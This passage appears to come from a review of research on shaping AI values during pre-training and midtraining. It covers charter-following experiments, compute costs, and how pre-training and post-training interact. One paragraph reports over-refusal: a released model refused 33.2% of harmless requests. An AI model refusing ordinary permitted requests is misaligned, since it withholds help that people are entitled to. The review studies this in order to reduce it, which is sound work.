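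In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) used models with up to 110 billion parameters. They midtrained one on 190 million tokens about a charter of rules for choosing trading ships, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 choices in which the charter and the lowest price pointed to the same ship. When the charter and the lowest price later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples with choices that favoured the lower price reduced this to 13%. The model could still recite the charter, and its responses expressed a preference for it.

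Earlier text can still influence what a model learns from post-training. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models with identical fine-tuning learned different values because they had first been trained on different descriptions of how they should behave. But Baines and colleagues' result suggests that this influence is strongest where the later examples don't determine which values the model should learn.

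### Costs and changes of mind

Scoring the text takes fairly little computing, because the classifier can be far smaller than the model in training, but repeating pre-training takes a lot. Each of Tice and colleagues' runs took about 20,000 hours of computing on NVIDIA's H100 chips, even though their models were far smaller than commercial ones. A developer who decides after such a run that the classifier was too strict has to repeat pre-training to include the deleted text, whereas correcting a reward model means repeating only the later stages of training.

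Korbak and colleagues suggest in their forum summary of *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* that a developer could reduce this risk by first trying out the judgements in fine-tuning an existing model, and using them in pre-training only after thorough testing. Adding text late in training avoids much of the problem, which is partly why OpenAI chose midtraining.

Early intervention can also make models less useful. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, the added documents lowered average scores on ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points, though Sam and colleagues saw no such loss. Maini and colleagues reported no increase in over-refusal on their own test, but when Minder and colleagues tested the released model, it refused 33.2% of harmless requests. Different post-training reduced this to 17.3% but made the model less resistant to attacks.

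The models given human judgements throughout pre-training in these experiments had at most 7 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how far the benefits extend to the largest models. The growing advantage that Minder and colleagues found is encouraging, but they tested only two model sizes and did not use reinforcement learning in post-training.

### Replace later feedback or add to it?

The results favour combining human judgements during pre-training with post-training, provided that the two suit each other. In *Safety Pretraining*, the model with safer pre-training text completed 11% of harmful prompts before post-training, but answered almost no harmful requests after it. Even the Meta method needs a post-trained model as its judge. But post-training can also undo some of the benefit. When the prompt did not ask for good behaviour, post-training raised the rate of bad choices by Tice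 and colleagues' best model from 9% to 13.2%. They attribute this to safety examples aimed at other risks. Minder and colleagues' early comments improved choices in the moral dilemmas only when the post-training answers matched the comments in style and values.

Each stage also does something the other does poorly. Pre-training covers far more situations than any set of comparisons, and it is the only stage at which a developer can keep knowledge out of the model altogether. In post-training, the model learns to answer requests, and developers can correct faults that appear only in use. Some developers already work at both stages. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes filtering the pre-training text, training a separate safety model with demonstrations and reinforcement learning, and then teaching the final model to match it.
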